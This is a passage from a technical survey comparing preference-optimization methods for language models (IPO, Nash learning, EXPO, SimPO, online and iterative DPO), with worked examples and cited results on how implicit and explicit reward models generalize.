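IPO also restores the penalty only in part. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of two paired answers, but not how far either probability moves from the reference model. Suppose there are three possible answers, the third appears in no comparison, the reference model is uniform and beta is 1. Policies with probabilities of (0.415, 0.252, 0.333) and (0.006, 0.004, 0.990) then have the same IPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar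 example, and their proof that the solution is unique assumes that μ can produce every answer the reference model can.

### What IPO gives up

IPO still fits differences between log-ratios, and by Theorem 1 the trained policy is optimal for some reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that their objective is the RLHF objective with the win rate as the reward. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free". The label is accurate in that IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry link between scores and choices, but IPO still uses scores.

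IPO loses information about cycles, as DPO does, because it still gives each answer a single number. In the earlier cycle, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each answer therefore has a win rate of 1/2 against an opponent that picks uniformly among the three, so the policy stays at the reference model.

The win rate also depends on the opponent. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) takes this dependence into account in its analysis of IPO. In the same cycle, if μ gives B 80% of the time and the other two answers 10% each, A has a win rate of 0.62 and C has 0.38. If μ mostly gives C instead, B has the highest win rate. The choice of the model that writes the answers therefore influences which answer wins. The scores DPO fits to a cycle also depend on μ. When choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, however, an unrestricted DPO policy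 trained on unlimited data ends up with the same reward gaps whatever the mix of comparisons, whereas IPO's gaps still change with μ.

### Preferences without a single score

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the inability to represent cyclic preferences a decisive disadvantage of score-based models. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) drop the score from the start and train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences, and its estimate for a pair essentially does not depend on which other answers were in the data.

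A cycle has no best answer, so the method needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, which means that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

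Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three groups of people. One group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the last always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are the same size, the population's preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third.

If the first group shrinks to 30.3% and the others grow to 34.8% each, the equilibrium moves only slightly, to 0.348, 0.348 and 0.303. A fitted reward puts answer 1 narrowly ahead, so a policy that maximizes reward always gives answer 1. If the first group grew slightly instead, that policy would always give answer 2.

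This comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which makes RLHF much less abrupt. With a uniform reference model and a beta of 0.1, RLHF's optimal probabilities for the shrunken group would be about 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32. RLHF would therefore not collapse onto one answer, though the equilibrium is still closer to the group sizes.

Munos and colleagues also use a KL penalty in their training method, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) restates their result that the penalized game has a single equilibrium. The current policy generates one answer, and an opponent generates the other. In one version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the initial one. The preference model's probability serves as the reward for a policy-gradient update. Nash learning therefore replaces the model of a single hidden score with a model of pairs, but keeps the other three commitments.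 Munos and colleagues note that a version of IPO that compares fresh answers from the current policy approximates the same equilibrium.

With the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy is still the RLHF optimum for one particular reward, which is the win rate against that same policy. But that reward is known only once the policy is known, so it cannot serve as an assumption about what people want. This approach therefore departs further from the use of a reward than IPO does.

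### EXPO and the case against log-ratios

Hu and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model and object to the log-ratio instead. They prove two results about a family of losses, including DPO and IPO, that compare how far the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have moved from those of the reference model.

The first result is that these losses cannot always improve the policy where the reference model is bad while preserving it where it is good. Suppose there are two prompts with two answers each, and on each prompt 73% of people prefer the first answer. Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities match these preferences, which here means 73% and 27%. The reference model already does this on one prompt but gives 50% and 50% on the other. Because people's preferences are the same on both prompts, minimizing the loss changes the odds by the same factor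 on both. DPO with a beta of 1 raises the first answer's probability from 50% to the ideal 73% on one prompt, but from 73% to 88% on the other.

The second result concerns what happens as beta varies. With a large beta, DPO and IPO stay at the reference model. As beta approaches zero, they put all the probability on the most preferred answer. Hu and colleagues want the policy to match people's preferences in that limit instead, and they prove that no loss in the family achieves this.

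Both results depend on that ideal. Exact RLHF would also move the good prompt to 88%, because its goal is to gain reward relative to the reference model. The theorems therefore count more against the goal RLHF and DPO share than against DPO's way of reaching it. Matching preferences makes sense for story openings, where variety is valuable, but not for arithmetic, where it would mean giving the wrong answer as often as people pick it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the right priority may depend on the application.

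Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), comes in two versions. One treats the policy's own probabilities as predictions of people's choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EXPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_\theta - [\lambda\, p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2\Big], \qquad p_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here p_ref is the same fraction for the reference model, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Averaged over many votes, the loss fits the policy to a weighted average of people's preferences and the reference model's. With λ = 0.5, the good prompt stays at 73% and the bad one moves from 50% to 62%. If everyone preferred the first answer to the bad prompt, the policy would stop at 75%, so a unanimous vote no longer overrides the reference model.

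The other version adds two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from RLHF's and becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any answer that the reference model can give. The first term is the DPO loss with a beta of 1 and the reference probabilities left out, so an answer's log-probability acts as its Bradley–Terry score. The policy that minimizes this term gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. RLHF would reach the same probabilities with a beta of 1 and a uniform reference model. EXPO removes the log-ratio reward, but it still describes people's choices with one score per answer.

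Hu and colleagues tested the first version on Llama 3 8B with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 questions against its own. With a correction for answer length, EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons, DPO 16.7% and IPO 13.3%. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO tied at 14.6%, and IPO won 11.2%. EXPO's lead over DPO thus depends on the length correction. IPO's last place suggests that fixing the always-wins problem does not by itself make a better language model.

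### Removing the reference model

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops the reference model. Hu and colleagues describe it as DPO with a constant in place of the reference probabilities, plus a required margin γ and division by the length of each answer, |y|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

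Replacing the reference model's probabilities with a constant is equivalent to using a uniform reference model. The KL penalty then becomes an entropy bonus, so the constant does not by itself break the link with RLHF. But a uniform reference model gives random strings the same probability as fluent sentences, so staying close to it does not keep the text coherent.

Dividing by length breaks the link between a reward and its optimal policy. Suppose a policy gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5 and a two-token answer a probability of 0.25, with 0.5 for each token. SimPO gives both answers the same score, β log 0.5. Under a uniform reference model, the RLHF optimum would give answers with equal rewards equal probabilities, but this policy makes the one-token answer twice as likely as the two-token answer. The trained policy is therefore not generally the best policy for the score that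 SimPO fits.

### What has to replace the derivation

The table shows which of RLHF's four commitments each method keeps.

| Method | One hidden score | High reward near a reference model | Separate learned model | Policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IPO | A win rate, without Bradley–Terry | Yes | No | No |
| Nash learning | No | Yes, with preference as the reward | Yes, for pairs | Yes |
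| EXPO | Yes | Reference model kept, goal changed | No | No |
| SimPO | Yes | No | No | No |

DPO's derivation justifies its loss by showing that, under ideal conditions, the minimum is the RLHF optimum. IPO and Nash learning offer similar guarantees for their own objectives, so a developer who accepts one of those objectives has a reason to accept the method. Hu and colleagues instead justify EXPO by properties they think a good loss should have. They consider this an advantage because EXPO has no connection to RLHF that early stopping and other common limits on training could weaken, as they already do for DPO.

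A loss can also work without being derived from RLHF. Liu and colleagues describe one such method, SLiC-HF, which appeared at about the same time as DPO. Its loss raises the preferred answer's log-probability until it exceeds the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, and a second term keeps a good example answer probable. The case for such a loss, like the case for SimPO, has to come mostly from experiments.

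Experiments can show that a loss produces good answers with particular models and data, but they give less guidance on what to do when the models or data change. SimPO's beta and margin don't have the meaning that DPO's beta gets from the RLHF objective, so a developer has to find good values by trial and error. Hu and colleagues add that SimPO needs special care to avoid overfitting and can never be trained to convergence. The policy that minimizes its loss is therefore not the one a developer wants, and the method has to include deciding when to stop training.

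## Whether the implicit reward can judge answers it was not trained on

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can score answers that no person has compared. To compare it with an explicit reward model, researchers fit both to the same preference pairs and measure accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

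In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit reward models using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three preference datasets, then tested on new pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two kinds of reward model did about equally well, with the explicit one ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit one was ahead in over 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% under such shifts, and by 7% at most. It also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the source of the answers.

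A few points of accuracy can matter when a reward model labels data for further training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then twice used a reward model to compare new answers and trained the policy on the results. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after the initial DPO training. The two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

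### Two scores from one network

The gap is puzzling because both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and minimize the same loss on the same pairs. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to how each kind computes its score.

A language model turns a text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that reflects much of the text's meaning. A final layer, with one row of weights per token in the vocabulary, turns this representation into probabilities for the next token. An explicit reward model replaces that layer with a single row of weights, u, and applies it to h(x, y), the representation of the prompt and complete answer. The implicit reward keeps the final layer and adds up the log-ratios of the answer's tokens. The explicit reward therefore depends on the answer's representation, while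 the implicit reward also depends on its exact words.

Suppose a prompt has four one-token answers, Yes, Sure, No and Nope. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.25, beta is 1, and the only comparison in the data favors Yes over No. The loss contains the log-probability of Yes minus that of No, which cancels the softmax's denominator. So if the hidden representations stay fixed, training changes only the rows of weights for Yes and No. The table shows the result after the logit of Yes rises by 1 and that of No falls by 1.

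| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.534 | 0.760 |
| Sure | 0.25 | 0.197 | −0.240 |
| Nope | 0.25 | 0.197 | −0.240 |
| No | 0.25 | 0.072 | −1.240 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its implicit reward has fallen because some of its probability moved to "Yes". "Sure" and "Nope" also have the same implicit reward, so it can't be used to tell which of the two is better.

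For an explicit reward model with fixed representations, one training step on a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l changes the score of a new answer y′ to a prompt x′ by

$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, g is the same kind of weight as in the DPO gradient, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. If Sure has a representation close to that of Yes, and Nope has one close to that of No, the step raises the score of Sure and lowers the score of Nope. The model can then rank the two correctly even though neither word appeared in the data.

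### What the theorem proves

Theorem 2 in the paper by Razin and colleagues turns the example into a general result. It makes three assumptions:

1. Training leaves the hidden representations fixed and changes only the final weights.
2. Every answer in the training data is one token long.
3. Each kind of reward model is able to rank all the training pairs correctly.

With a small enough learning rate, both models then fit the training data perfectly. On pairs of one-token answers that did not appear in the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however good the hidden representations are. As in the example, this is because training never changes the rows of weights for unseen tokens, so their log-ratios stay equal to one another.

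Of the directions that separate preferred from rejected answers in the training data, one has the widest margin. After enough training, the explicit reward model is guaranteed to correctly rank every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The guarantee could cover nearly all new pairs if the representations group answers by meaning, but otherwise it covers few.

The theorem is about answers that were not in the training data. Razin and colleagues cite a result by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts when the answers are the same as in training. In ordinary use, though, the answers are almost always new.

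### How the ranking can reverse

With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than guess. The change in a new answer's implicit reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, with a token a from the new answer and a token b from a training answer. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' contexts, multiplied by the coefficient

$$\rho(a,b) = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(a\mid c_b) - \pi(b\mid c_a) + \sum_{v}\pi(v\mid c_a)\,\pi(v\mid c_b)$$

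where c_a and c_b are the texts before the two tokens, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The terms for the preferred training answer are added, and those for the rejected one are subtracted.

Suppose a preferred answer contains "agree" where a paraphrase has "concur", and each word has a probability of 0.5 in either context. The coefficient is 0.5 for "agree" paired with itself and −0.5 for "concur" paired with "agree". If the contexts are similar, training on the preferred answer therefore lowers the reward of its paraphrase. The signs flip for a rejected answer, so making "disagree" less probable raises the reward of "object". A paraphrase of the rejected answer can then receive a higher reward than a paraphrase of the preferred one.

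Razin and colleagues found this reversal in an experiment. Their prompts asked whether a language model agreed with a statement, and they wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward models had an accuracy of 1 on new prompts, while the implicit ones had an accuracy of 0.019 on new prompts and 0.022 on the training prompts.

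The hidden representations could change in this experiment, so the effect does not depend on holding them fixed. But the training data contained only eight different answers, repeated across many prompts, which makes it unusually easy for the model to fit their exact words. A nearly complete reversal would be surprising with ordinary preference data, where the answers vary far more.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

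Razin and colleagues also used ordinary preference data. They started from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on either UltraFeedback, which covers general conversation, or RewardMATH, which covers math. For a token-level shift, they kept the same kind of content but changed the wording. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback answers or translate them into French or Spanish, and they tested the math-trained models on math pairs from another benchmark, RewardBench. For a domain shift, they tested the models on a different subject. The table gives mean accuracies.

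| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

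The explicit model's lead is largest in the fifth row, where the subject stays the same but the implicit reward falls almost to chance. The explicit model also does better on the paraphrases and translations, but it scores almost nine points lower there than on the original answers, so it is sensitive to wording too.

Under domain shift, the implicit reward does as well as an explicit reward model or better. After training on math, both are close to guessing. After training on conversation, the implicit reward leads by ten points, and wording alone does not explain that lead. Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work and say that other factors probably affect how the two generalize.

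The test data may be part of the explanation. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in RewardBench's math pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. A reward model that scores boxed answers higher can do well on these pairs without evaluating the math. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. The formatting difference could have helped both implicit and explicit reward models, including the explicit one that reached 98.8%.

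The two studies disagree on new pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap, while Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap on UltraFeedback. The studies used different models and training settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on both. Their disagreement about shifts between datasets is easier to explain, because they tested different tasks. Lin and colleagues tested conversation, summaries and question answering, and left math and code to later work. The implicit reward's lead in Razin and colleagues' study comes from math and code. The evidence that the implicit reward generalizes worse to new wording is therefore fairly strong, but it has not been shown to do worse on new subjects in general.

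### Recognizing a correct answer without producing one

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can recognize correct answers while remaining almost unable to produce them. This is evidence against another cause some researchers have suggested for the gap, that an implicit reward model might have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They suggested this because raising an answer's implicit reward also raises its probability relative to the reference model.

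Their Theorem 1 shows that when answers are either correct or incorrect, an implicit reward can place every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may produce one only about seven times in a trillion.

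In one experiment, an implicit reward model learned to judge answers it could not produce. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Pythia-1B was trained as both an implicit and an explicit reward model, on pairs containing one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%. When asked to produce a route, the implicit model never gave a valid one, even for networks in its training data. The experiment measured only how accurately the models ranked answers, so it leaves open whether the difficulty of producing answers affects the policies that DPO and RLHF train.

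Razin and colleagues also ruled out two smaller differences as causes of the gap. The implicit reward uses the representations of unfinished answers, which might be misleading, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of every intermediate token, and when they trained implicit models without a reference model.

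### Scoring the steps of a solution

Despite these weaknesses, implicit rewards have been useful for judging reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a mistake in the last line does not count against all the correct lines before it. Labeling steps is expensive. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, continues each partial solution several times and checks how often the continuations reach the right answer.

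Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, instead train a log-ratio reward on complete solutions and compute it on partial ones. They prove that for a partial solution of t tokens,

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})} \;=\; \beta\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r_\theta(y)/\beta\big)\,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big]$$

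The right-hand side is a kind of average of the implicit reward over the ways the reference model might finish the solution. In the earlier example, the opening token shared by B and C had a log-ratio of 0.496. The reference model continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and their implicit rewards are −0.027 and 0.973. The weighted average of the exponentials of these rewards is 1.642, and its logarithm is 0.496. This is between the mean reward of the two continuations, 0.373, and the higher of their rewards, 0.973.

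*From r to Q* had made a similar connection for DPO, and Yuan and colleagues extend it to any loss that trains a log-ratio, including losses that use single solutions marked correct or incorrect. The equation again holds regardless of what the models have learned, so the step scores are only as good as the implicit reward of the complete solutions.

To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 math problems from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and checked the final answers. They trained reward models on these solutions, then had three different language models write solutions to new problems and used the reward models to pick one of 4, 16 or 64. With DPO as the training loss, the chosen solutions were correct 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd and 49.1% for the best publicly available reward model they tested.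 Choosing by the probability that the Llama model gave each solution before this training yielded 45.8%, so DPO added 4.6 points. Math-Shepherd also used about 39 times as much compute as one of the implicit reward models.

The best of these judges were poor at solving the problems themselves. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before training and 25.8% after DPO training. KTO, a loss that uses single labeled answers, produced the weakest of the implicit judges but was the only one to improve problem solving, to 46.6%.

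The fall to 25.8% suggests that the implicit reward ranks many wrong solutions above right ones. If it ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one, training would have multiplied the probability of each correct solution by a larger factor than that of any incorrect one. A model sampling from its own probabilities would then solve at least as many problems as before. The wrong solutions ranked too high are presumably ones that the three other language models rarely write, so choosing among those models' answers would not expose the problem.

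Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, later used implicit step rewards in reinforcement learning. They start with two copies of a fine-tuned model, one as the policy and one as the reward model. In each round, the policy writes new solutions, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. They use these results to update the reward model, then train the policy on both the results and the reward model's token log-ratios. After 240 steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven math and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained only on final results. Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model throughout training was essential. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents that take a series of actions.

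### Good totals and unreliable steps

Because the loss constrains only the sum of the log-ratios, an implicit reward can rank complete solutions well and still score individual steps badly. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities. It first used reward models to choose among solutions written by the same model that had supplied the training data. It then used them to find the faulty step in solutions from ProcessBench, which have a different format. The explicit baseline is a model called Q-RM. Results are given as accuracy for choosing solutions and as F1 out of 100 for finding faulty steps. F1 penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

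| Base model | Choosing solutions: Q-RM | Choosing solutions: DPO | Faulty steps: Q-RM | Faulty steps: DPO | Faulty steps: repaired implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

DPO's implicit reward scored within a point of Q-RM at choosing solutions, but was clearly worse at finding faulty steps on three of the four models. The faulty-step test changes both the format and the task, so it does not show how much of the drop in performance comes from each.

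The last column shows the fix that Gao and colleagues propose. For every partial solution, they divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens so far and train the result to predict whether the finished solution was correct. The reward is still a log-ratio, but training now constrains it at every point where someone might later use it. This version did slightly better than Q-RM on three models and much better on the fourth. Gao and colleagues therefore do not consider the log-ratio itself unsuitable.

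The quality of the step scores also affected later training. On Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning with a final-answer checker averaged 14.5% on five math benchmarks. Adding DPO's step scores lowered the average to 14.0%, and adding the repaired scores raised it to 16.3%.

### Faults of explicit reward models

The explicit reward models used for comparison in these experiments are not very reliable themselves. Wu and colleagues altered pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting the text in quotation marks. The accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary conversation and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Some leading reward models did worse than guessing after certain changes.

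Explicit reward models also struggle when people want different things from an answer. *RMGAP* (2026) tests them on a wide range of preferences, including stylistic ones. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the stronger models in the comparison, picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time, but only 49% from a larger set.

A developer can at least find such faults in a separate reward model before training a policy on its scores. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This cut the loss of accuracy on conversation from 15.3 to 7.9 points, though accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. It also reduced the loss from other kinds of changes, which the training had not covered. Policies that used this model gave better answers than those that used the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

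### Using the implicit reward to check the policy

Developers can test an implicit reward by altering answers and comparing its rankings with people's choices. Implicit rewards can also help train models. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training pairs by the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the log-ratio between an aligned model and its reference model in place of an explicit reward when training another model.

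The implicit reward is much less useful for checking the policy that defines it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it equals beta times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is positive whenever the two differ. By this measure, any change from the reference model looks like an improvement, even one that makes the answers worse.

In the running example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose faulty training produces a policy that gives A, the worst answer, a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. With a beta of 1, the implicit rewards are 0.588, −1.792 and −1.386. Their average is 0.370 over the policy's answers and −0.521 over the reference model's, so the policy appears to have improved. An explicit reward model that had learned the true rewards would give averages of 0.15 for the policy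 and 0.70 for the reference model, and the developer would see that the policy had become worse.

The implicit reward also changes with every update. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards earlier in a training run had limited overlap with those at the end. A rise in the average score between two checkpoints may therefore come from better answers, a change in the scoring, or both. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* counts it as an advantage that the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy, because an explicit reward model can become outdated as the policy's answers change. That is a reasonable argument for using the implicit reward to choose training data, but the same property is a defect when the reward is used to check the policy, because the score changes along with what it is supposed to measure.

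Saving a copy of the policy and the reference model solves part of the problem. The copy's log-ratio is a fixed reward that a developer can use to score answers from later policies or different ones. Cui and colleagues also keep their implicit reward model separate from the policy, although they continue to update it. A score is thus a poor check because it comes from the same network as the answers, not because it is a log-ratio. But a saved copy still cannot reveal the errors of the policy it came from, and later policies trained from that one may inherit them.

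An explicit reward model is not fully independent either. It is trained on the same human comparisons, so it can reproduce their mistakes, and in RLHF the policy is trained to score well on it. Cui and colleagues warn that optimizing against a fixed reward model eventually leads to over-optimization, after which its high scores are no longer evidence of good answers. New human comparisons are a better test of either method and would quickly expose the faulty policy above, but collecting them at every checkpoint is slow and expensive.

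For routine checks between rounds of human comparisons, a developer using DPO could train an explicit reward model on the same pairs and use it only for testing. This would require one more training run, for ordinary classification, and no reinforcement learning. The policy would never train on the reward model's scores, so it would have less opportunity to exploit the model's faults than it has in RLHF.

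## Whether training on the model's own answers is the real difference

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues first proposed it, removes both RLHF's separate reward model and its sampling of new answers from the policy. A direct comparison of DPO with PPO therefore can't show which removal matters. The table separates the two changes by which reward is used to score the answers and where the answers come from.

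| | Fixed set of answers | The policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit reward model** | DPO on a fixed set that a reward model has labeled | RLHF with PPO; online DPO with labels from a reward model |
| **Implicit reward** | DPO as first proposed, with human labels | Iterative DPO in which the policy labels its own answers |

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but, as Lambert describes it, generates new answers from the current model and adds a preference signal during training. Iterative DPO works in longer rounds. The latest policy answers a set of prompts, a scorer labels the answers, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the next round. The scorer can be a reward model or the implicit reward from the previous round.

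Under ideal conditions, it makes no difference whether the policy's implicit reward or a separate reward model scores the answers. In the running example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and DPO with a beta of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Suppose this policy labels its own answers according to its implicit reward, and a second round of DPO trains on those labels with the policy as the reference model. The second round applies the same reward again and gives probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. A single round with a beta of 0.5 would have given the same probabilities. Labels from a reward model that had learned the true rewards would also lead to this policy.

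In practice, both a separate reward model and the reward implicit in the policy contain errors. When the policy labels its own answers, it repeats its errors in the labels. If it wrongly ranks A above C, it labels new answers using the same mistaken preference, and training on those labels moves it further in the wrong direction. A separate reward model may make different errors.

Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, described in the previous section, covers three of the four cells. After offline DPO, further training on the policy's own answers helped much more when an explicit reward model labeled them than when the implicit reward did. But this is a single result for a small model, and the later rounds also added training.

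A reward model also lets RLHF train on prompts without human labels, so in a comparison of RLHF and DPO, the two methods can differ in their training prompts as well as in the scorer and the answers.

### Why new answers should add nothing

Swamy and colleagues argue that the policy's own answers should be redundant in the ideal case. They support this with the equivalence theorem described earlier and with the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model's scores are derived from the human comparisons, so using them to label new answers adds no information about people's preferences.

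Finding the best policy doesn't strictly require sampling either. Given a reward model, a program could in theory work backwards from the scores of complete answers to the value of every partial answer. These values determine the optimal policy. But a real language model has far too many possible answers to do this.

A further theorem gives a case in which the policy's own answers have no effect on the average update. The training method SPIN treats a human-written example as the preferred answer and one of the policy's own answers as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a variant with a linear loss, the average update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on the human-written examples. Pushing down the probability of every sampled answer equally has no average effect, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. In this kind of update, the policy's own answers can therefore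 affect the average only if some of them score higher than others.

### A gap under controlled conditions

Experiments nevertheless show an advantage to training on new answers. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO in every run, so differences between DPO and PPO could not affect the results. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained on the same preference data. It differed mainly in having a layer that outputs a score.

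Offline DPO trained on the human-labeled pairs. For online DPO, the starting model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected answers. Both runs used the same settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o then judged summaries of 600 posts. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons.

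A round of online DPO also improved the policy that offline DPO had produced, and by more than a second pass over the human-labeled pairs did. The reward model had seen no additional human data. The training was only loosely "online", because the policy wrote all its answers before each round rather than during it. The new pairs also had an advantage, since the best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more than two arbitrary ones.

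Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap:

- **Extra answers make the problem easier to solve.** Filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier, even when the original squares already determine the solution. New answers might similarly reduce the work of finding a good policy. But adding prompts without human labels, which nearly tripled the training data, barely improved the results.
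- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** The human comparisons covered answers from many different models. The researchers replaced them with pairs that the starting model had written and GPT-4o had labeled. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy.
- **Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers.** The separate reward model was already more accurate on new pairs from the same dataset, so unfamiliar answers cannot be the whole explanation. A score based on the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model was less accurate, and DPO's implicit reward was less accurate still.

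The experiment with GPT-4o labels also suggests a simpler explanation, that much of the original gap depended on which model generated the answers. When the offline pairs came from the starting model, online DPO from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. Passing the labels through a reward model gave no clear benefit in that round. The benefit appeared in the next round, when the reward model scored answers from the improved policy.

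The accuracy results are also relevant to self-labeling. Using DPO's implicit reward to pick the best of several of the DPO policy's own answers improved the win rate, but the separate reward model picked considerably better answers. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result, although it tests selection among finished answers rather than repeated training on them.

### A simple scorer and a narrower search

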